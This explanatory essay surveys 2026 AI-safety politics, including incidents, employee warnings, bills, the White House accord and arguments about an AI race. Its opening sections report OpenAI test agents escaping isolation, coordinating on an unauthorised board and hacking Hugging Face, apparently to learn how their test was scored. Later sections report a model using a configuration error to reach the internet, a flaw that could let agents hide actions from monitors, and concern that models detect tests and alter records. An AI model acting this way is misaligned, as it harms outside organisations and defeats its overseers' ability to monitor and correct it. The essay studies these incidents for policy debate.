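On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal test of hacking skills, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that OpenAI had not released the model behind the agents and that the test prompted it to pursue "advanced exploitation". The agents were meant to stay inside a closed environment but reached the open internet. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. OpenAI did not realise its agents were responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

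METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined an attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

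The incident matches a failure that safety researchers had predicted for years, in which a system pursues its assigned goal by means its developers did not allow. It does not show that an AI system will attack people unprompted, because OpenAI had told these agents to hack. Anthropic soon disclosed that its models had also broken out of tests and into outside organisations. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

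### "Pacing the Frontier" and Coxon's resignation

In late July employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter signed by more than 1,300 of them, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). The signatories called for tools that could deliberately slow automated AI development. This was a smaller request than the six-month pause requested in 2023, since a company could support building the tools without agreeing to use them on any particular date. But these signatories worked for the companies that would have to slow down, while those in 2023 had mostly been outsiders.

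Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a post on X on 8 September. He had worked on AI training for three years, at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He believed Anthropic's staff had, but were still racing to build superintelligence, AI far beyond the best human minds, because they trusted no rival to build it as carefully as they would.

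Two colleagues still at Anthropic responded publicly to his description of their beliefs. Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that employees worried more the more senior they were. *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a New York Times article carried by The Straits Times, quotes an internal message from another employee: "It's what we've all been saying."

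This is good evidence that the fear is sincere and common at Anthropic, but weaker evidence that it is justified. The estimates also differ. Coxon's "end of the decade" means about 2030, while Hubinger's period runs to 2036 and he may think extinction much less likely than not. Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, who typically gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or a similar disaster, or 10 per cent when the question specified loss of control. But that survey set no deadline, so a similar number implied a much less urgent danger. The two survey answers also conflict, because extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Different respondents answered the two questions, but the mismatch suggests that such figures are rough impressions.

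Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity when he left (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). His posts drew more than 100 million views within days. Others looked for ways to speak out without quitting ("voice" without "exit", in Hirschman's terms). On 10 September, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She urged those who stayed in their jobs to consider how to use their leverage. Some insiders have recorded testimonies for a website called From Inside.

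### Amodei's essay and the hearings

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after Coxon's post. He wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed only to the first proposal, the outside evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment, and Musk also agreed with the essay.

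Companies found it harder to promise to coordinate the pace of AI development. The Straits Times reports that their leaders feared an agreement to slow down would break antitrust law, and worried about Chinese competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to go public. Anthropic hoped for a valuation approaching $2 trillion, and investors would be paying largely for future progress.

Kokotajlo argued before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that the companies had agreed to slow down but had not done so (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*; Kokotajlo, 2026). He said OpenAI and Anthropic planned to reach superintelligence by automating AI research. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement, because each generation of AI does more of the work of building the next. He gave a 50 per cent chance that companies would automate the research by the end of 2028.

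His main fear was that developers would stop noticing when something had gone wrong. Models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test reveals less about behaviour elsewhere. Developers have been able to read much of a model's reasoning as it works, but he expected this reasoning to become less informative. A model that is very good at hacking might also alter the records of what it did. He said the agents in the July attack had scored reasonably well on alignment tests beforehand.

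Kokotajlo asked the companies to be far more open, complaining that METR had been able to examine only one of several incidents and had only six days on OpenAI's premises. He also asked them to cut the share of their computing power that goes to AI research and development from about half to, for example, 10 per cent. Progress would probably slow by less than this fivefold cut, because researchers would drop their least useful experiments first. To tell real restraint from public relations, he suggested watching whether progress towards automated research slows. This test is sensible, but outsiders could apply it only if the companies first granted the openness he asked for.

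*It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that all 51 members of the New York City Council attended a hearing on a package of AI bills on 5 October. Coxon came voluntarily, while Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified under subpoena. Coxon now said that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path. He also said that AI writes most of the code at these companies and that people no longer review it very carefully, a claim that is easier to check.

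Turner described trying to change Google from the inside. He opposed a Pentagon contract that he said contained no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and sent the head of Google DeepMind 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures. By his account, the two executives who received the proposal never finished evaluating it, and Google signed the contract in the meantime. He left in June. His account is only one side of the dispute, but it fits the pattern in Westin's case studies of corporate whistleblowers, who went public only after private channels had failed.

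### Company pauses and the White House accord

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. OpenAI still began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public release at the time, on 28 August. In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models again. It tightened security, had teams of agents look for ways out, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October.

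The companies decided for themselves when to stop, what the pause covered and when it was safe to continue. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

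On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists four layers of control. Companies are to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have an independent board committee read the audits and enforce repairs. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

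The signatories met administration officials on 3 December and set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim to" review compliance by the January deadline. These deadlines make failure easier to see, but the companies still choose their own auditors and standards.

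The accord might gain some legal force indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive business practices, is investigating several AI companies. If a company publicly promised an audit and then skipped it, the commission could try to treat the promise as deception, but nobody has tested this. A new federal Super Intelligence Force is also studying how existing liability laws apply to AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the force must report by about the start of February, 120 days after its creation on 4 October.

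### Talks with China

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in late September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. Before Trump's November visit to China, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, his aims were to avoid misunderstandings, share methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and open a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

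Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. According to China's account of the meeting, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. A channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents could be valuable even without a treaty, since an attack by runaway agents might look like an attack by a government, but it would not limit what either country builds.

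On 16 November the US Commerce Department adopted a binding rule restricting Chinese developers' ability to rent advanced chips through data centres abroad. The rule followed a scandal over Nvidia's sales and was meant to slow a rival rather than make AI safer.

### Congress and the elections

Within three days of Coxon's post, dozens of members of Congress had called for action, most of them Democrats. Solender found the Republican leadership in no hurry, and one senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The House had only four more working days before the elections. The main bills on frontier AI came from both before and after his resignation:

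| Bill | Origin | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Grew out of a June 2026 draft | Independent audits and incident reports; the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced 23 July | Companies must be able to shut their systems down, and the Homeland Security Department could order them to |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September, after Coxon's post | Bars the release of superintelligence and pauses advanced development until a safety agency exists |
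| American AI Security Act | Announced 18 September, introduced 10 November | The National Security Agency reviews powerful models for at least 30 days before release, unless it misses its deadline |

None of the proposals had become law by early December. The Associated Press reported no clear consensus on which ideas might reach a final bill. Lawmakers also disagree about whether federal rules should override stricter state ones. Representative Lori Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws and to require audits of recursive self-improvement, but her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes.

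Some of the drafting would also need work. The Kill Switch Act covers incidents outside structured tests, in systems a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a test of an unreleased model, even though Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the criteria in the ban on superintelligence include the ability to enter secured computer systems without permission. This is a problem because OpenAI's agents had already shown that ability in July.

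On 19 November, House members launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Representative George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) presents it as the first of its kind. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans. It plans to promote bills and to gather experts quickly when an AI system malfunctions, but as a caucus it cannot issue rules or subpoenas.

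By then voters had given Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026) reports that 56 per cent of voters in NBC's exit poll called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their House vote. The poll combined the two subjects in one question, so it cannot show how many of these voters were thinking about catastrophe. The item ranked last of five issues, far behind corruption and the cost of living.

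A survey that August suggests that many had more local worries. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* gives people's reasons, in their own words, for opposing data centres. Damage to the environment came up in 28 per cent of answers, quality of life in 15 per cent and utility bills in 10 per cent. Another 13 per cent expressed general distrust of AI and its industry, which need not mean fear of extinction. In September, 64 per cent of respondents to an AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast, but voters who thought so may have been worried about jobs or their children.

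The new majorities make hearings and subpoenas likely but do not guarantee a law. Lau and colleagues' count, in Lau and colleagues' November roundup, gives the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill, its supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber, or up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators:

290 − 259 = 31 and 67 − 56 = 11

In late 2026, the binding rules on frontier AI were therefore still mainly California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, both of which predate the July break-in.

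### What the warnings added to the incidents

The timing rules out some claims that the 2026 warnings led to policy. The FRONTIER Act developed from a June draft, and on 2 June Trump had ordered a voluntary system for government review of new models. The Kill Switch Act came two days after OpenAI's disclosure and more than six weeks before Coxon resigned.

The documents also suggest that the incidents influenced the response. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the caucus's founders cited the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's disclosures as reasons for acting. The White House accord commits companies to stop their models from hacking or entering systems in unexpected ways, which is what happened in July. According to the published summaries, it does not commit them to the slower pace that Amodei and the letter's signatories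 wanted. OpenAI's September pause followed another escape by one of its models. The employees' letter may have influenced the August pauses, as Nolan suggests, but a company whose agents had just attacked another firm had ample reason to stop and investigate even without the letter.

Coxon's clearest effect was on attention and official debate. The break-in had been public for seven weeks when he resigned, but the rush of statements from Congress came in the next three days, when Senator Bernie Sanders also announced his bill to ban superintelligence. Amodei's essay appeared that same week with a title that echoed the employees' letter, which suggests that staff influenced how he framed his proposal. However, he had called for AI regulation long before, and Anthropic had its own incidents to explain.

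The insiders also gave officials information that they could not have learned from the damage at Hugging Face. Marks, Hubinger and Kokotajlo explained that developers had no reliable way to align more capable systems, so better isolation might not be enough. A legislator who read only OpenAI's disclosure could have concluded that the break-in came from a badly configured hacking test and that better isolation would fix the problem. Kokotajlo also drew attention to other incidents that METR had not been allowed to investigate.

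Comparison with 2023 suggests that the incidents also had some effect. That year, famous researchers asked for a pause but had no accident to cite, and no major company paused. In 2026, companies stopped some training after their own systems had escaped. But by then AI was much more capable and the public was more hostile to the industry, so the break-in was not the only difference between the two years.

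### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics have long suspected AI companies of warning about their products to sell them, since calling a technology dangerous implies that it is powerful. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep learning team, said some large companies were spreading fear of extinction to bring about rules that would burden their open-source competitors. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that corporations may use safety concerns to obtain regulations that serve as a "moat" against competition. *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) also reports a suspicion that executives want to present themselves as the technology's best stewards.

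The charge is strongest against executives such as Altman and Amodei, who can warn of disaster, keep building and use both to raise money. It poorly explains the behaviour of Coxon, who gave up equity in a company close to a huge public offering, and Kokotajlo, who had been prepared to lose most of his family's wealth. Coxon's four months at Anthropic may have limited what he had earned, and public attention can be rewarding, but accusing the company of gambling with people's lives would be an unlikely way to market it. Employees who stayed and agreed with Coxon risked annoying an employer that was about to sell shares.

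Whether regulation favours large firms depends on how legislators write the rules. The Kill Switch Act would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if offered to others, earned at least $500 million the year before, so most start-ups would be exempt. A general licensing system that required expensive audits of every developer could well protect the leading companies. Kokotajlo's proposal to cut research computing would hurt those companies most, and it is hard to see what OpenAI or Anthropic would gain from it.

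None of this shows whether the danger is real. The Air Force was wrong about the missile gap, in which it had an interest, but Szilard was right about the physics of chain reactions even though he wanted funding to research them.

### Researchers who think the danger is exaggerated

Some AI researchers objected to the 2023 pause letter because they thought it drew attention away from harm AI was already causing. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors of a well-known critique of language models replied that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and fed the industry's hype. They wanted rules to address worker exploitation, biased systems and the concentration of power, and they asked companies to disclose their training data. Much of that agenda is compatible with concern about catastrophe. Both groups want more openness from companies, and they compete mainly for legislators'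 limited time.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, rejects the prediction itself. He has argued that language models lack the understanding of the physical world that human-level intelligence requires, and that an intelligent machine would have no desire to dominate unless someone built that desire into it. The July attack makes his second argument less reassuring, because OpenAI's agents did not need a desire for power to break into another company. Trying to understand how a test was scored was apparently enough. The attack does not refute his view that such systems will stay far short of the abilities needed to threaten humanity.

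Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue more broadly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is likely to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They think people can keep control with familiar methods such as limited permissions, monitoring and systems that fail safely, and they doubt that anyone can align a model well enough to make these methods unnecessary. Someone who holds this view can read the Hugging Face incident as a serious but ordinary security failure. OpenAI had not isolated its test properly and took a week to trace the attack, and its later repairs were largely to block internet access and fix software flaws.

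Kokotajlo answers that such methods depend on noticing when a system misbehaves, which he expects to become harder as models learn to recognise tests and conceal their actions. The evidence so far is mixed. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, METR could reconstruct much of what the agents had done from their messages, and OpenAI's own agents helped find the remaining holes. But the alignment tests had given little warning, and the reviewers found a way for agents to escape monitoring. Letting outside evaluators predict a model's behaviour before the next dangerous test, and then publishing how often they were right, would provide better evidence.

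## Campaigning against an AI race: the arguments, the methods and the evidence

Anyone who asks an AI company or a government to slow down will hear that a less careful rival would then develop the technology first. Companies usually mean another company, and American officials usually mean China. The same fear led Szilard to seek Roosevelt's help in 1939 and Truman to approve the hydrogen bomb in 1950. Campaigners have to answer this argument before they can expect anyone to give up a lead.

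### How racing erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of teams competing to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

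A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards that rival. If *e* = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to it. Losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s*. The follower has no reason to cut its precautions as long as:

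*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without inviting a challenge, so its safety level is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

The model also gives the average risk before anyone knows who will lead. If each team's capability falls at random between 0 and 1, the formulas produce these results:

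| Teams and enmity | Average risk if no team knows any capability, including its own | Average risk if every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% |

More rivals and more hostility between them increase the danger. More surprisingly, so does information about each other's capabilities, because a leader that knows a rival is close cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

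In this model, to claim that a worse actor would win is to claim that *e* is high. The claim may be true, but if both sides believe it, both have more reason to take risks.

In the model, no team can decline to build the AI, though many campaigners want teams to do so. The model also assumes that all teams feel the same enmity, know exactly how much risk they are taking, and choose a safety level once instead of adjusting it over the years. In *ai arms race*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, commenters proposed adding a government regulator and pointed out that some safety work may also make a system more effective, in which case precautions would sometimes help a team win. Because of these simplifications, the percentages are not forecasts, but the model does show how teams that all fear a disaster can still make one likely.

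### Belfield's lessons from two mistaken races

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, questions whether there is a race. In *Are you really in a race?*, he argues that the Manhattan Project's scientists and the analysts who believed in the missile gap sped up dangerous technologies to beat rivals who had no project on the Manhattan Project's scale. That project cost about 0.4 per cent of American output in its peak year. He thinks fear of Germany may have brought the atomic bomb forward by a decade. Without that fear, the bomb might have arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, when international control would perhaps have been easier to negotiate.

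Belfield also sees a resemblance between people who worry about AI and the missile analysts at RAND. Daniel Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks there in his first summer, and he and a colleague turned down a generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect it. Belfield has heard people concerned about AI say the same about pensions. The resemblance is a reason to check their claims carefully, but people can be just as anxious about a real danger.

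Belfield draws three lessons:

- Before supporting a sprint, be highly confident that a rival is already sprinting. Signs might include leading researchers who stop publishing, unusual government spending or new concentrations of computing power.
- Be careful when officials insist on secrecy, because it can protect a false belief and isolate people who doubt it.
- Scientists should not give up their power easily. Governments need their support to start a sprint and their labour to finish it.

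One reader replied that Belfield was judging with hindsight. In 1939 a Nazi monopoly on the bomb was a real possibility, and waiting for certainty might have been disastrous. Belfield agrees that starting the project was defensible. His case is stronger for later events, since most scientists stayed at Los Alamos after the German threat had gone, and the United States kept building missiles after satellites had shown there was no missile gap.

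Another reader objected that two chosen cases cannot show that people usually overestimate their rivals. Belfield accepts this and says he meant to offer a cautionary tale. He also mentions other mistaken races. In the mid-1950s the United States expanded its bomber fleet to more than 2,500 aircraft because it expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range bombers, but in 1956 the Soviets had only 30 of their new M-4 bombers. Soviet leaders expanded their germ-weapons programme partly because they assumed the Americans were cheating too. But some races were real, such as the one to build the hydrogen bomb, and American officials underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. Nobody has counted enough cases to say which mistake is more common.

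Belfield advises seeking information about whether a second team exists. This differs from the information that Armstrong and colleagues found increases risk, because they assumed that every team is racing. If there is no second team, the leader has no reason to cut precautions, but if monitoring reveals a rival close behind, the pressure to cut them will probably grow.

### When winning is not worth it

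Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, argues that although governments and companies may all be hurrying to build AI, this does not prove that hurrying is their best strategy, even if they are selfish. In a true arms race, each side does better by speeding up, regardless of what the other does. This need not hold if the technology could destroy whoever builds it first.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team with enmity of 0.5 gets a payoff of 0.5 if a completely careful rival wins, so it should prefer that outcome to winning with a safety level of 0.4. It would still have reason to compete with a reckless rival, so each side needs some reason to trust the other's precautions.

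Grace's distinction affects what campaigners should try to do. If the incentives do reward speed, persuasion will fail without an enforceable agreement. If leaders have misjudged their own interests, better evidence of the danger could lead each of them to slow down for selfish reasons. But nobody can yet measure the chance of disaster, and a leader who puts it at 1 per cent will still think the race is worth winning.

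### Is China racing?

Chinese companies want to build advanced AI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said his goal is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive said his company would pursue superintelligence. At the start of 2026 the research group Epoch AI calculated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Chinese demand for American chips is also strong. Lau and colleagues describe a scandal over allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, helped provide restricted chips to China.

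The same facts are consistent with ordinary commercial competition. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mainly about spreading AI through industry and public services. Bank of America forecast that China's total investment in AI would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan in 2025, or 0.4 to 0.5 per cent of national output. That meets Belfield's spending benchmark, but much of the money was for data centres that run everyday services. Alibaba planned to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, less than Amazon alone invested in 2025.

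This evidence shows that Chinese companies are competing hard, but not that the state has a project to reach superintelligence first. A secret project might leave few public traces, and Xi Jinping's statement in November 2026 that AI must stay under human control does not rule one out, because a government that was racing could say the same.

Even if China is racing, American companies may not have to go as fast as they can. A lead of several months would allow a short delay. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so slower American progress would probably slow them too, just as the Soviet bomb would have taken longer without spies in the Manhattan Project. OpenAI's closest competitors are mostly American companies, which a single American law could restrain. Chinese competition is therefore a much stronger objection to a long halt by the United States alone than to a delay of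 a few months or to better security to keep rivals from stealing the technology.

### Do extinction warnings distract people?

Critics of the 2023 pause letter argued that talk of extinction distracted from harm AI was already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI.

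The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and disinformation, which concerned them more throughout. This is good evidence against the claim that ordinary people can worry about only one kind of harm at a time. The experiments did not test whether legislators with little time left before an election would neglect one problem to work on the other.

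Alarming messages may attract attention without winning much support for policy. A 2024 study of climate messages tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Gloomy messages increased people's willingness to share information on social media by about 12 percentage points. Asking people to write a letter to a child in the future raised support for climate policy the most, but only by about 2.6 points. No approach persuaded participants to put more effort into a tedious task that paid for planting trees.

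Campaigners may not need to change many minds about AI. Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, and 80 per cent wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed. Only 9 per cent preferred speed with fewer rules. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that autumn for the Future of Life Institute, 64 per cent said superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe or should never be built. The institute campaigns for that position, so its choice of questions should be treated with some caution. Gallup asked people about a trade-off but did not mention China, and neither poll shows how many people would change their vote over AI.

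### Persuasion, resignation and lawsuits

People who campaign inside a company have to influence its executives or board, and their strongest leverage is that skilled staff are hard to replace. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

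OpenAI's staff exercised even more power in November 2023, when more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman. He was back within days. The staff were defending their chief executive, and his return also protected a planned sale of their shares. Staff could also threaten to leave over safety, but such a threat would be harder to organise if it reduced the value of their shares. AI-related shares fell worldwide on 14 September 2026, after the heads of several companies had called for a slower pace, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

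A resignation has to reach people who can act on it, such as journalists, former colleagues or legislators. Reuters linked growing alarm in Washington to Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic that month. Senators were then negotiating a duty-of-care bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. Reuters did not report that Coxon caused the negotiations. President Trump, whose signature the bill would need, said existing powers were adequate. The best evidence that resignation can change a decision is still Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which led the company to change its contracts.

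Litigation has to persuade judges or officials who can enforce the law. OpenAI's restructuring is the most useful example. In 2024 the company planned to free its business from the control of its non-profit parent. Elon Musk sued, former employees supported part of his case, and a coalition of critics petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In May 2025 OpenAI said the non-profit would keep control, citing discussions with civic leaders and both attorneys general. The attorneys general could have blocked the plan, so their involvement probably mattered more than the public criticism.

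OpenAI's non-profit already had legal duties that officials could enforce. Suing over a disaster that has not happened would be much harder, because courts normally require a plaintiff who has been harmed or faces imminent harm. Lawsuits can also make a slowdown harder, as AI companies discovered in September 2026.

### Open letters, protests and elections

An open letter shows politicians and journalists how many people share a concern, and who they are. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it was safe and strong public support for it. It drew more than 100,000 signatures, but no government adopted the ban. The employees' letter of July 2026 had far fewer signatures but is more likely to have influenced companies, because its signatories did the work the companies would have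 to slow down.

Protesters have to win public sympathy or make a company's conduct hurt its own interests. The best evidence that protests can work comes from other movements. Economists studied the Tea Party rallies of 15 April 2009 by comparing American counties where it rained that day with similar counties where it did not. Rain kept people at home for reasons unrelated to politics, so the comparison was somewhat like a random experiment. Counties with good weather had larger rallies and more Republican votes in 2010. The economists estimated that each extra protester led to 7 to 14 extra votes. The Tea Party was a large national movement with a major party to vote for, and campaigners against an AI race have had neither.

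Disruptive protests have more mixed effects. In six experiments published in 2020, people expressed less support for movements that used extreme tactics such as blocking roads. Researchers surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted a motorway in 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, and the rise was linked to greater awareness of the protest. The survey had no comparison group unaffected by the news, so other events could explain a change of that size. Disruption may increase support for moderate groups while reducing support for the groups that carry it out.

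Protests aimed at AI companies have produced little visible change. Dozens of people from the campaign group PauseAI gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025 to complain that Google had released a model without promptly publishing its safety tests. Sixty British parliamentarians made a similar complaint that August, which Google rejected. In September a protester outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco went on hunger strike for about a month, but the company did not stop its work.

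Election spending works only if it changes votes or makes politicians fear that it will. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in early 2026. Research suggests that such spending changes few votes directly. A study of 59 experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 American presidential campaign found that seeing an advertisement changed voting intentions by less than one percentage point on average.

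The threat of spending may matter more than the advertisements. The cryptocurrency industry spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections, and the next year Congress passed a digital currency law that the industry wanted. President Trump also supported the law, so the spending was not the only cause. It is hard to judge from the November 2026 elections whether either side spent its AI money well, because AI ranked far behind the cost of living in the exit poll.

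### Agreements that rivals can check

A verifiable agreement needs the support of rival governments, above all those of the United States and China. It would address the fear that a worse actor will get ahead more directly than any other method, because each side could see that the other had also slowed down. Armstrong and colleagues suggest such agreements as a way for teams to escape a dangerous race.

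Inspectors could begin with large data centres, which are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Signatories would register their chips and allow inspections.

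No such treaty exists, so the evidence for this method is mostly historical. The 1963 test ban covered only explosions that other countries could detect without inspectors. An AI treaty might likewise cover large training runs first and miss smaller ones. That would be a serious gap, because researchers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computing power.

A measure against China might later help inspectors count chips under a treaty. Eastland reports that the three export measures approved for the defence bill include the Chip Security Act. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three, said exported chips should carry tags so that officials could tell which country they went to. Inspectors might use the same technology, though China would have little reason to trust tags that only Americans controlled.

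### Lobbying against restrictions

Technology companies have spent years trying to replace state AI laws with a single, lighter federal standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the case made by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Developers can reasonably complain that following dozens of different rules is expensive.

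The CCIA also estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this was extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the group's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity. It does not subtract the cost of any accidents those laws might prevent.

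The industry has had both successes and failures. In 2024 several leading companies opposed California's first major AI safety bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it, but he signed a narrower one a year later. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association had asked for a veto.

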